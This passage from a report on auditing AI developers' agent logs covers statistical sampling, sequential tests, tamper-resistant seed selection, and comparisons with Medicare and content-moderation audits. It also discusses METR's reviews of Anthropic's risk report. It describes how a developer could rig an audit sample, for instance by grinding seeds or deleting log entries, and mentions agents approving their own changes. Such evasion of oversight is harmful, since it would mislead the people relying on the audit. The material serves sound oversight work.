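Estimating each group separately gives the right total, while pooling them underestimates it by about 7,500 sessions. Sekar and Deming recommended this kind of division. It can't help estimate the 20,000 sessions in the earlier example, because the recorded sessions contain no information about machines that neither record covered.

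Missed matches raise the estimate instead. If mismatched clocks caused the auditor to miss 5% of the 56,000 true matches, the estimated total would rise from 100,000 to about 105,000. When the matching is reliable and the two records probably have gaps in the same places, the auditor should treat the estimated total as a minimum and the log's estimated coverage as a maximum.

### Keeping the selection out of the developer's hands

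A developer that controls the random selection can get a sample with no deviations from a log that contains many. Computers usually make random selections from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sample. If 5% of a log's entries are deviations, about one seed in 21 gives a sample of 59 entries with no deviations. A developer that knew which entries were deviations could try seeds until one produced such a sample, which would take a computer less than a second.

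Election audits guard against this by finalizing the records before anyone knows the seed. In Colorado, officials roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to get a 20-digit seed. An audit of agent logs could work in much the same way.

1. The developer makes a fixed copy of the agent log and of each independent record, and numbers the entries.
2. It publishes the number of entries and a fingerprint of each copy. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a whole file. Changing a single character in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one.
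3. The auditor publishes the sample size and the program that will make the selection.
4. Somebody draws the seed in public.
5. The auditor runs the program, requests the selected entries, and checks them against the fingerprint.

The log has to be final before anyone draws the seed, or the developer could alter the chosen entries. The auditor shouldn't choose the seed alone, because a developer that failed the test could accuse the auditor of searching for a bad sample.

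The auditor can check a single entry without a copy of the whole log. The developer fingerprints every entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and continues until only one fingerprint is left, which it publishes. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of a billion entries, the developer then supplies the entry and about 30 other fingerprints. This helps when the log contains secrets the developer wants to keep on its premises.

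A fingerprint can't show that the log was complete or truthful when the developer made the copy. A developer that fingerprints its August log in mid-September has had weeks to delete entries. Publishing a fingerprint every night would reduce that time to hours, and fingerprinting the scheduler's records each night too would make it harder to remove a job from both the log and those records.

Members of the public can rerun the program and confirm that the auditor selected the right entry numbers. In a typical election audit, observers can also watch officials examine the ballots. Research logs are too sensitive for observers to see, so the public would have to trust what the auditor says the selected entries contain.

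## Can an auditor stop early or keep adding to the sample?

An auditor can do either, but only by choosing a method that allows for it before opening the first item. The 59-item test has a less than 5% chance of passing a log with a 5% deviation rate because the auditor evaluates the sample only once. An auditor who finds a deviation and keeps adding items until the result improves gets extra chances to pass a bad log.

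### What repeated looks do to the risk

Suppose the true deviation rate is exactly 5%, so the log should fail. The auditor checks 59 items and finds one deviation. The usual sample size that allows one deviation is 93, so the auditor checks 34 more. If there are still too many deviations, the auditor extends the sample to 124 items, which allows two, and so on. Each sample size, used alone, has at most a 5% chance of passing the log. The last column, calculated from the binomial formula, shows the chance that the log has passed by that point.

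| Items checked so far | Deviations allowed | Chance that the bad log has passed |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 10.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 11.7% |

If the log were long enough, an auditor who kept adding to the sample would eventually pass it. Some ways of enlarging a sample do less damage. Two of the large audit firms allow the sample to be doubled after one deviation, which raises the risk of the 59-item test only to 5.6%, because a log with too many deviations is unlikely to yield 59 more clean items. The stated risk is still wrong, though, and the auditor could have avoided this by planning for a second step.

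### Samples planned in steps

Audit guides allow sequential samples, in which the auditor fixes the size of each step and the stopping rule before starting. This standard four-step plan is for a tolerable rate of 5% and a 10% risk of overreliance.

| Items checked so far | Pass the log if deviations total | Check more if they total | Fail the log if they total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 to 3 | 4 |
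| 101 | 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 |
| 152 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 203 | 3 | – | 4 |

The risk over all four steps is 9.8%. At this risk, a single sample with no deviations needs only 45 items. The first step has five more, which help offset the risk added by letting the auditor continue after finding a deviation. If the true deviation rate is 0.5%, the auditor checks about 65 items on average, compared with 77 for a fixed sample that allows one deviation.

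Two steps are often enough. For a 5% risk, the auditor could check 65 items and pass the log if all are clean. If there is exactly one deviation, the auditor would check 42 more and pass the log only if all 42 are clean. A log with a 1% deviation rate would fail about 26% of the time, close to the 24% for a fixed sample of 93, but the auditor would check only about 79 items on average.

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that can stop after any item. The auditor picks an acceptable deviation rate, say 1%, and an intolerable one, say 5%. After each item, the auditor divides the probability of the results so far at the 1% rate by their probability at the 5% rate. A clean item multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.95, about 1.042, and a deviation multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The log passes when the ratio reaches 20 and fails when it falls to 1/20.

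A log passes if the first 73 items sampled are clean, and each deviation raises the number of clean items needed by about 39. For a log with a 1% deviation rate, the test takes roughly 110 items on average, compared with 181 for a fixed sample with similar risks.

### How election audits decide when to stop

Risk-limiting audits of elections also have no fixed sample size. Officials draw paper ballots at random until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. According to *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021), the chance that an audit confirms a wrong result is at most a small, preset number called the risk limit. If the audit doesn't confirm the wrong result, it continues to a full hand count, which corrects it. If the announced result is right, the audit always confirms it eventually.

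In an audit of a two-candidate election, officials score a ballot for the announced winner as 1, a ballot for the loser as 0 and an invalid ballot as ½. The announced winner really won if the average score of all the ballots is above ½. With more candidates, officials compare the winner with each loser. Waudby-Smith and colleagues simulated an audit of the district of Waterloo in Canada's 2019 election, where the winner had 31,085 of 63,708 votes, and it confirmed the result after about 160 ballots.

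Closer contests require larger samples. In a ballot-polling audit, officials use only the votes on the sampled ballots. In a ballot-comparison audit, they compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it. Halving the winning margin roughly quadruples the sample for polling but only doubles it for comparison. Fuller and colleagues cite an estimate of around 1,200 ballots for a comparison audit in Connecticut with a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit. An auditor who has the developer's label for every session can use the more efficient comparison method, checking those labels instead of estimating the share from scratch.

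An auditor of agent logs can't fall back on a full count, so the plan needs a maximum sample size. If the evidence is still too weak when the sample reaches that size, the auditor should report that the figure is unconfirmed.

A developer may also make several claims. If the auditor confirms the report only when every claim passes, the auditor can test each claim at the full 5% risk limit, because a report with a false claim passes only if that claim passes. An auditor who publishes a separate interval for each of five figures, and wants 95% confidence in all five together, needs stricter limits, such as 1% each.

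### Betting against a deviation rate

The mathematics behind these audits is easiest to understand as gambling. Suppose an auditor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that 5% of a log's items are deviations. At fair odds, a $1 bet that the next item is clean wins 1/19 of a dollar, or about 5 cents. If the auditor bets 80% of the money each time, a clean item multiplies it by 1.042 and a deviation multiplies it by 0.2, the same multipliers as in Wald's test.

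If the true rate is 5%, the bets are fair and the auditor's money stays the same on average: 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who makes only fair bets, and can't go into debt, has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. This holds no matter when the gambler stops. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 5%.

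The 59-item test amounts to staking all the money on each item. The money grows faster this way, reaching $20.60 after 59 clean items, but a single deviation permanently reduces it to zero. An auditor who wants to be able to continue after a deviation has to hold some money in reserve, which in this example raises the number of clean items needed from 59 to 73.

To get an interval rather than a pass or fail, the auditor bets against every possible rate, with a separate $1 for each. The interval consists of the rates against which the money has never reached $20. Repeating this after every item gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval guarantees 95% coverage only at a sample size fixed in advance. *CELEUS* (2026), a paper on testing language models, makes the same point about evaluators who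 keep checking an interval and stop when they like the result.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues write the argument as follows. Let N be the number of items, Xᵢ the score of the i-th item drawn, and μ a possible value for the average of all N scores. If μ is correct, the average of the items left before the i-th draw is

Cᵢ(μ) = [Nμ − (X₁ + … + Xᵢ₋₁)] / (N − i + 1)

After t draws, the money bet against μ has grown or shrunk to

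Mₜ(μ) = Π [1 + λᵢ(Xᵢ − Cᵢ(μ))], multiplying from i = 1 to t

The stake λᵢ can depend on earlier results but not on Xᵢ, and must be small enough to keep the total from going negative. For the true average μ*, Ville's inequality gives

P(Mₜ(μ*) ≥ 1/α at any t) ≤ α

The confidence sequence contains every μ for which Mₜ(μ) is below 1/α. Positive stakes increase Mₜ(μ) when scores are higher than expected under μ, so they give a lower limit on the average. To get an upper limit on deviations, the auditor can score clean items as 1 and deviations as 0.

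### Risk-limiting financial audits

Shekhar and colleagues extended this method to totals, where some items matter more than others. Let M(i) be the recorded size of item i and M*(i) its true size. The item's misstated fraction is f(i) = |M*(i) − M(i)| / M(i), and its weight π(i) is its share of the recorded total. The auditor wants to know the misstated fraction of the whole total:

m* = Σ π(i) f(i), summing over all the items

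An (ε, δ) risk-limiting financial audit produces an interval no wider than ε that contains m* with probability at least 1 − δ. For the invented total of 12 million agent-hours, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 would give a 95% confidence interval at most 600,000 hours wide. Because f uses the absolute difference, overstatements and understatements add up instead of cancelling, so m* can be large even when the total is exactly right.

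The auditor draws one item at a time and never draws the same item twice. Before draw t, the auditor gives each remaining item i a probability qₜ(i). If the draw selects item Iₜ, the auditor checks it and calculates

Zₜ = f(Iₜ) × π(Iₜ) / qₜ(Iₜ)

Dividing by the probability, as in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, makes Zₜ equal on average to the misstated fraction that remains among the unchecked items, whatever probabilities the auditor chose. The auditor can therefore bet on Zₜ in the same way as on a ballot. Also, m* can't be lower than the misstatement already found, or higher than that amount plus the weight of everything still unchecked.

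The sampling probabilities affect how soon the audit can stop. In theory, the best probabilities are proportional to π(i)f(i), the amount of error in each item, because every draw would then give the same Zₜ. The auditor doesn't know those amounts in advance, so Shekhar and colleagues offer three practical alternatives.

- With no predictions, select items in proportion to their size, as in monetary-unit sampling.
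- With predictions S(i) that are known to be close to f(i), select in proportion to π(i)S(i).
- With predictions of unknown quality, select by size and use the predictions only to adjust the results.

The adjustment works because the auditor knows the classifier's predictions for every item. If the selected item has a higher predicted error than the average for that draw, Zₜ is probably too high as well. The auditor can correct for this by adding βₜUₜ to Zₜ, where Uₜ is the item's prediction minus the average prediction for that draw. The auditor estimates βₜ from earlier draws. If predictions and actual errors are unrelated, βₜ moves towards zero, and so does the correction.

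The team tested these methods on simulated sets of 200 transactions, with ε and δ both at 0.05. Large transactions were on average between 10 and 1,000 times the size of small ones. Selecting by size beat uniform selection in all four set-ups, over 500 trials each. Without the limits that hold with certainty, uniform selection had to check every transaction. When predictions were within 10% of the truth, using them to select items reduced the work further. When the predictions' accuracy was unknown, the adjustment saved a lot of checking if they were closely related to the errors and little otherwise.

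Another experiment used real prices from house sales in King County in the United States, with errors generated by a machine-learning model. The audits covered 250 sales, using predictions whose correlation with the errors was 0.71 or 0.82. Selecting by size again clearly beat uniform selection, and the better predictions saved more work. These experiments are good evidence about which strategy to choose, but much weaker evidence about how many sessions an auditor would have to read from a log of millions, because the sets were tiny and the errors were invented.

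### Later tests on real labels

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods on labels that experts had corrected. One dataset had 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. The table shows the median number of records an expert had to check to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points, at 95.5% confidence.

| Method | Records checked |
|---|---|
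| Lin and colleagues, predictions steer selection | 603 |
| Lin and colleagues, random selection | 814 |
| Fixed sample, approximate formula | 1,481 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, predictions adjust results | 2,016 |
| Earlier confidence sequence without predictions | 4,021 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, predictions steer selection | More than 5,000 |

Trusting predictions too much can keep the interval wide, as the last row shows, because records the model rates as safe have almost no chance of selection and may still contain errors. Lin and colleagues avoid this by reserving part of each draw for purely random selection. Their method had the lowest median number of checks on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, Shekhar and colleagues' adjustment had a lower median (233 against 281), but about a quarter of its trials didn't reach the target within 5,000 checks.

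Lin and colleagues also tried a shortcut that relies on a statistical model of the errors. It estimated the diversity of species after only about 250 checks. Its interval contained the true value at the stopping point in 96 of 100 trials, but the intervals contained it throughout in only 71, so the shortcut is unsuitable for an auditor who might stop at any moment.

Steering helps less in some other work. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that uniform selection could compete with choosing questions adaptively. A sequential test can also miss small errors. *Token Inflation* (2026) added between 1,000 and 3,000 tokens to reported counts. The test missed the smaller additions, and among the larger ones it detected the biggest soonest.

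### Letting a classifier steer an audit of agent logs

In this invented example, a log has 100,000 sessions, and an auditor wants to know how many are in the wrong category. A classifier flags 10,000 of them and predicts that 30% of these are misfiled. It predicts 2% for the other 90,000, so the predicted rate for the whole log is 4.8%.

Following Lin and colleagues' rule, the auditor makes each group's chance of selection depend mainly on its size multiplied by its predicted standard deviation. One-tenth of the chance is reserved for random selection from the whole log. The next session then has a 25% chance of coming from the flagged group, which holds 10% of the log. After reading it, the auditor calculates a score:

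score = predicted rate for the log + (group's share of the log / group's chance of selection) × (result − predicted rate for the group)

The result is 1 for a misfiled session and 0 for a correct one.

| Session drawn | Score if correctly filed | Score if misfiled |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | −7.2% | 32.8% |
| Not flagged | 2.4% | 122.4% |

Individual scores can be absurd, but their average is right. If the predictions are accurate, it is 4.8%. Now suppose the classifier is useless and 10% of sessions in both groups are misfiled. Flagged sessions have an average score of −3.2% and the others 14.4%. Weighting these by their 25% and 75% chances of selection gives 10%, the true rate. (The small change in the groups as the auditor removes sessions doesn't affect the argument, since the auditor updates the sizes after each draw.)

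Poor predictions make the audit take longer instead. To reach the same precision as simple random sampling, the auditor needs about a third fewer sessions with accurate predictions and nearly a fifth more with the useless classifier. It is therefore reasonable to guide selection with even the developer's own classifier, although the auditor couldn't rely on its labels.

The guarantee still depends on several conditions:

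- Every unchecked session has a known chance of selection above zero, and the draw is really random.
- The auditor fixes the predictions, probabilities and stake for each draw before opening the session.
- The possible error in each session has a known limit. Shekhar and colleagues assume that f(i) is at most 1, which fails for any session that lasted more than twice its recorded time.
- The auditor counts every session drawn, including those whose records are missing.
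- The log is complete, and the readers judge each session correctly.

Entries from the same session also can't count as separate draws. If the auditor reads several, the session's average result should supply one score.

### A log that grows every day

Continuous auditing spreads the work over the quarter and can reveal problems while people still remember what happened. But an auditor who stops early has learned nothing about sessions that haven't happened yet. Suppose a log has a deviation rate of 1% in July and August and 15% in September, after the developer replaces its agents. If each month has the same number of sessions, the rate for the quarter is 5.7%. An auditor who stopped at the end of August would probably have concluded that the quarterly rate was well below 5%.

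Some methods for datasets that grow over time assume that this kind of change doesn't happen. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses AI judges to set the probability that a person checks each item as it arrives. On a set of chatbot comparisons, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. But it assumes that all the items come from one unchanging distribution, which is unlikely for a developer that replaces its agents every few months.

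A safer plan is to treat each quarter as a separate population. Each night, the developer freezes that day's log, and a publicly drawn seed gives every session a 1-in-5,000 chance of selection. A quarter with 3.7 million sessions would yield a sample of about 740, or eight a day, which readers can check as they arrive. When the quarter ends, the auditor shuffles the results into a random order and calculates the confidence sequence. If the interval is still too wide, the auditor draws more sessions from the whole quarter and continues the same calculation.

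The auditor should fix the following before the quarter begins:

- the claim, the sampling unit, and the rule for deciding what counts as a deviation
- the tolerable rate and the risk limit
- the chances of selection and the formula for setting stakes
- the maximum number of sessions to read, and what the report will say if the auditor reaches it

The number of readers, the order of their work and the date they finish can all change. A classifier used to steer the extra draws can change too, provided each new version is in place before the next draw. If the auditor reaches the maximum, the latest interval is still valid, so the report could say, for example, that the evidence supports a limit of 6% but not the planned 5%.

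An auditor who reports every quarter also risks a wrong conclusion each time. If each of four independent reports has a 5% risk of error, the chance of at least one error in a year could be almost 19%. To keep the risk for the whole year to 5%, the auditor can allow 1.25% for each quarter, which raises the smallest clean sample for a 5% tolerable rate from 59 sessions to 86.

That division works only for a fixed number of reports. For audits with no planned end, *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) gives each report a smaller risk than the last. In the simplest form, report number t gets a risk of 6δ/(π²t²), and the risks never add up to more than δ. With δ at 5%, the auditor would need 69 clean sessions for the first quarterly report and 123 for the fourth. Most readers care mainly about the latest report, so a separate 5% risk for each quarter is also defensible if the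 auditor states it plainly.

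## What have outside checks of comparable records found?

Random samples have worked well for checking records too numerous to read in full, and people have mostly argued about what counts as an error, not how many items to check. The longest-running example is Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Outsiders have also checked content moderation figures, which are more like an AI developer's because they rest on judgements about an enormous number of posts. Outside reviews of Anthropic's research have so far relied on benchmark scores, internal data, surveys and interviews, not a random sample of agent sessions.

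### Errors in Medicare payments

Traditional Medicare pays hospitals and doctors for each service, which produces roughly a billion claims a year. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, estimates how much it paid improperly. According to CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*, reviewers check a stratified random sample of claims each year against Medicare's rules on coverage, coding and payment. For the 2025 fiscal year, they estimated that 6.55% of payments, or $28.83 billion, were improper.

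Reviewers judge a claim by comparing the provider's bill with the patient's medical records, which they request from the provider. CMS then weights the results to represent all claims, much as an auditor would weight results from the strata of an agent log.

From 1996 to 2002, the health department's inspector general used a sample of about 6,000 claims. According to CMS, this was large enough to produce a national rate but too small for separate rates by type of service, type of provider or contractor (the private companies that process claims). GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged the method for fiscal 2004 adequate, partly because the sample had grown to about 120,000 claims. It had since fallen to 50,000, according to a presentation by CMS (2016).

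The breakdowns need many more claims because each estimate uses only part of the sample. If 10% of claims were improper, a simple random sample of 6,000 would have a margin of about ±0.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. If that sample were divided equally among 50 contractors, each would have 120 claims and a margin of about ±5.4 points. A developer that wants figures for every team and every model will also need a much larger sample than one that wants only an overall figure.

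The federal standard is looser than these sample sizes suggest, requiring CMS to estimate the rate only to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The rate fell from 7.66% in fiscal 2024 to 6.55% in fiscal 2025. If its estimates had only just met the standard, CMS could not have distinguished that 1.11-point drop from chance.

The rate is hard to interpret, in large part because paperwork is missing. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) states that the rate doesn't measure fraud, and that in most cases of improper payment the reviewer had too little documentation to decide whether the payment was proper. In Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, the improper payment rate was 6.12%, and insufficient documentation accounted for 77.17% of that. Without those cases the rate would be about 1.4%.

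Neither number is the share of money Medicaid should have kept, because some of the undocumented payments were probably proper. CMS counts them for the same reason auditors count untestable items as deviations, but an auditor of agent logs should publish separate figures for items that lack documentation and for confirmed violations. Most readers would draw different conclusions from "6% of changes lacked a verifiable approval" and "agents approved 1.4% of changes themselves".

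In the federal programme that subsidises private health insurance, about 43% of improper payments went to the right recipient for the right amount, but the payment process had broken a rule. A session would be a similar case if its researcher approved a change in a chat message rather than in the required system. It would be a deviation if the developer had claimed that people followed the approval procedure, but not if the claim was only that people approved the changes.

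The Medicaid estimate also combines three years of reviews, with about 17 states reviewed in each. This is a sensible way to spread the work when a programme's rules change slowly, but the average is slow to reflect changes that do occur. CMS attributes the latest increase to the return of eligibility checks that states had suspended during the pandemic, and the average reflected that change only gradually. A developer that replaces its agents every few months shouldn't pool its results over anything like three years.

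### Demanding money back on the strength of a sample

Medicare also uses samples to recover overpayments from individual providers. A contractor draws a random sample of one provider's claims, works out the overpayment in each, and projects the total to all of that provider's claims for the period. The provider then owes the projected amount, even though nobody has read the claims outside the sample.

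To make this fairer, Medicare usually demands less than the best estimate. Its *Program Integrity Manual* tells contractors to use, in most situations, the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval. Suppose a provider submitted 10,000 claims, and a sample of 100 has an average overpayment of $100 with a standard deviation of $200 (invented figures). The best estimate of the total is $1 million. The standard error of the average is 200/√100, or $20, so the lower limit is

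10,000 × (100 − 1.282 × 20) = about $744,000

With 400 claims and the same average, the limit would be about $872,000. The government therefore bears most of the cost of a small sample. The inspector general normally recommends an even lower limit, one that should exceed the true overpayment only 5% of the time. For the sample of 100, that limit is about $671,000.

In *Chaves County Home Health Service v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal appeals court allowed Medicare to project from a sample, rejecting providers' long-standing objection that the law entitles them to a decision on each claim. A provider can still dispute the reviewers' decision on any sampled claim. In the example, winning back a single $500 claim would reduce the best estimate by $50,000. The provider can also challenge the sampling itself, so the contractor has to keep enough documentation for someone else to reconstruct the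 frame and the selection.

Congress restricted the practice in 2003. Contractors may project an overpayment only if the level of payment error is sustained or high, or if attempts to educate the provider have failed. This seems a reasonable safeguard, although the same law bars providers from appealing the finding that their error level was high enough.

The same lower limit would suit an outsider who accused a developer of exaggerating its agent-hours, because it allows for the chance that the sample was unlucky, which would be the developer's obvious defence.

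### Checking the figures on content moderation

Social media companies publish figures much like those of AI developers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports how many posts it acted on, what share of them it found before any user complained, and how often people see material that breaks its rules. It estimates the last figure, which it calls prevalence, by sampling views of posts and having reviewers label them. Sampling views instead of posts gives a post seen a million times far more weight than one seen twice, just as sampling hours gives more weight to long sessions.

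The share of posts found before users complained is the least informative of the three measures, because it covers only the posts that Meta acted on. Suppose a company removes 1,000 posts, and its software found 970 of them first. The company would publish a share of 97%, but if another 9,000 posts that broke the rules stayed up, the software found under 10% of the total. Anthropic's count of blocked agent decisions has the same limitation.

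In 2020 Facebook promised to submit its metrics to an outside audit, and it later hired the accounting firm EY. EY assessed the metrics for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that they were fairly stated and that the company's internal controls over them were suitably designed and working effectively. Meta published the result in May 2022.

EY's conclusion is useful, and it shows that an accounting firm is willing to sign an opinion on figures built from millions of judgements. But EY assessed the figures against criteria Meta had specified. Somebody who thinks Meta defines hate speech too narrowly can accept EY's opinion and still believe the prevalence figure is too low. Similarly, readers could accept an opinion that Anthropic had calculated its 26% according to its own definition of "leads" and still disagree with the figure because they disagree with the definition.

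The European Union's Digital Services Act has since required platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers the company's legal duties, including publishing figures on moderation, and the auditor gives a positive, positive with comments, or negative opinion. The first reports appeared in late 2024.

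The European Commission's detailed rules require reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels, but don't set a sample size. The auditor must choose a sampling method and size that make the sample representative, taking into account changes to the service during the year and relevant features of its algorithms. An auditor of agent logs should adopt the same requirement, since developers often replace their agents. The rules leave the rest to professional judgement, as financial auditing standards do.

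### How well do auditors choose and use samples?

Christensen and colleagues surveyed six large audit firms, all of which permit haphazard selection in at least some tests of amounts. Three said they require a larger sample for such tests, and the other three do not. The AICPA's guide suggests increasing the sample size by between 10% and 50%.

Making a sample larger doesn't remove bias in how it was chosen. Christensen and colleagues cite experimental work by Hall and others, published in 2012, as evidence that auditors may struggle to choose unbiased samples without a random method. That research found that the way a listing presents its entries can affect which ones people choose. A similar bias in sampling an agent log could be serious. Suppose 10% of sessions are long and 20% of those are deviations, while only 2% of the short ones are. The true deviation rate is 3.8%, but a reader who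 is half as likely to pick each long session as each short one will find about 2.9% on average. A 50% larger sample would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring that average closer to the true rate.

The samples can also be very small. In tests of amounts, one firm accepts a confidence level as low as 30% when other evidence is strong. At that level, seven items without errors are enough to support a tolerable error of 5%. Most samples contain between 10 and 100 items, and one firm requires at least 25 when it tests a public company's revenue. If 25 items are selected with probability proportional to size and none contains an error, the 95% upper limit on overstatement is about 11% of the total. Like small tests of controls, such samples are defensible only alongside other evidence.

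Some audit teams go wrong after they find an error in a sample. One firm told Christensen and colleagues that its teams sometimes fail to project an error because it looks small. In the example of 12 million agent-hours, five hours of error in the sample projected to 100,000 hours. Another firm said that most auditors can't calculate a projection by hand and don't understand which errors make it large. PCAOB inspection reports had noted similar confusion about sample errors in 2008.

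Teams can avoid projecting an error by calling it an anomaly. One firm forbids this. Another estimated that its teams do this less than half the time when they test amounts by sampling, and it doesn't require them to consult anyone outside the team first. An auditor of agent logs should have a program calculate the projection as soon as the readers enter their results, and should publish any error left out of it along with the reason.

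### A conclusion that rested on 16 answers

In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

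The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months and with modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

If the 16 respondents had been a random sample of a large staff and all had said "unlikely", up to 17% of the staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. METR nevertheless rated the small sample as a minor issue and the coarse answers as a significant one. That ranking is right, because asking 1,600 people would have shown more exactly how many staff thought the chance was below 50%, but the chance itself could still have been 45%.

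METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, because its own experiments with software developers had shown that people are bad at estimating how AI affects their work. The survey's wording may also have influenced their answers. Staff learned from the title and opening that the company would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a safety threshold, and the key question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

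Anthropic followed up only with the five of the 16 participants who had at first given an answer other than "unlikely", asking them to clarify their answers. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, although it had only summaries of them. Rechecking only the unwelcome answers can bias the result even when everybody is honest, because it can correct mistakes in only one direction. An audit of agent logs would have the same problem if the developer could contest every deviation and nobody rechecked the items that had passed.

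METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information from the review or veto it, but made no redactions and let METR publish.

### What METR found about the speed of Anthropic's research

METR's assessment in November had far better access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models and included staff surveys.

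METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
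| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

Changing the analysis lowered the estimate to 1.1 or 1.4, both below the confidence interval. The interval accounts for chance under one method, but not for the possibility that another method was better. METR's overall judgement allowed for a wider range, and it said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

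METR was more tentative about the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. For anyone interested in how much research AI does, the 80% is the most important figure, but it has the least support from measurement. A random sample of sessions couldn't have established it either, because logs record what agents did, not how fast the research would have gone without them. A sample could have tested some steps in the argument, such as how much of the work on training methods the agents carried out.

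Anthropic's public and private accounts differed slightly, but a small difference can matter near a threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning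 threshold.

Outsiders can't repeat most of this work because Anthropic redacted material, which it said it did to avoid helping other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on them, so readers at least know where the gaps are. An audit of a sample of agent logs might need less redaction, because a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to train a model from a result like "three deviations in 473 changes", but could learn a lot from a chart of algorithmic progress.

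One planned check would have come much closer to an audit of a published figure. METR was going to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between safety work and improving its models' capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This means that METR didn't verify one of the figures Anthropic considers easiest to verify, and that the company could decide which of its figures METR checked. It doesn't show that the published split is wrong.

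METR has potential conflicts of interest. It takes no payment from Anthropic, but the company let it use its models for free for the work. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Medicare's reviewers face much less risk of losing access, because a hospital that withholds its records loses the payment.

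### Which of Medicare's advantages could an auditor of agent logs have?

Medicare's sampling works largely because of arrangements that were in place before anybody drew a sample. Agent logs have some of them.

| What the auditor needs | Medicare claims | Agent logs |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list of items | Medicare pays only for claims it receives, so every payment has a claim | Work can go ahead without a log entry, and OpenAI admits some gaps |
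| Random selection | CMS draws the sample by computer | Just as easy, once the developer has fixed a copy of the log |
| A written rule for errors | Detailed rules on coverage, coding and payment | Feasible for hours and approvals, much harder for "leads" |
| Evidence outside the list | Medical records, which the provider keeps | Scheduler and server records, which the developer keeps |
| A penalty for missing records | The payment counts as improper | None, unless the developer agrees to one in advance |
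| Somebody to check the checker | GAO reviews the method, and providers can appeal | No settled arrangement |

Evidence is a weak point in audits of both medical claims and agent logs. A provider that bills for a visit that never happened can also write a medical record of it, and a reviewer who sees only the paperwork may approve the claim. Agent logs may have an advantage because several programs record the same session automatically and a cloud company may hold some of the records.

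The complete list is harder to reproduce, since it depends on incentives. Doctors rarely forget to submit claims, because they want to be paid, but a researcher loses nothing when a new tool fails to log its sessions. A developer could create a similar incentive by having its model servers reject any internal request without a valid session number. A researcher whose tool wasn't connected to the log would then find out within seconds and have a good reason to connect it.

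## How much confidence would a full sampling plan give, and at what cost?

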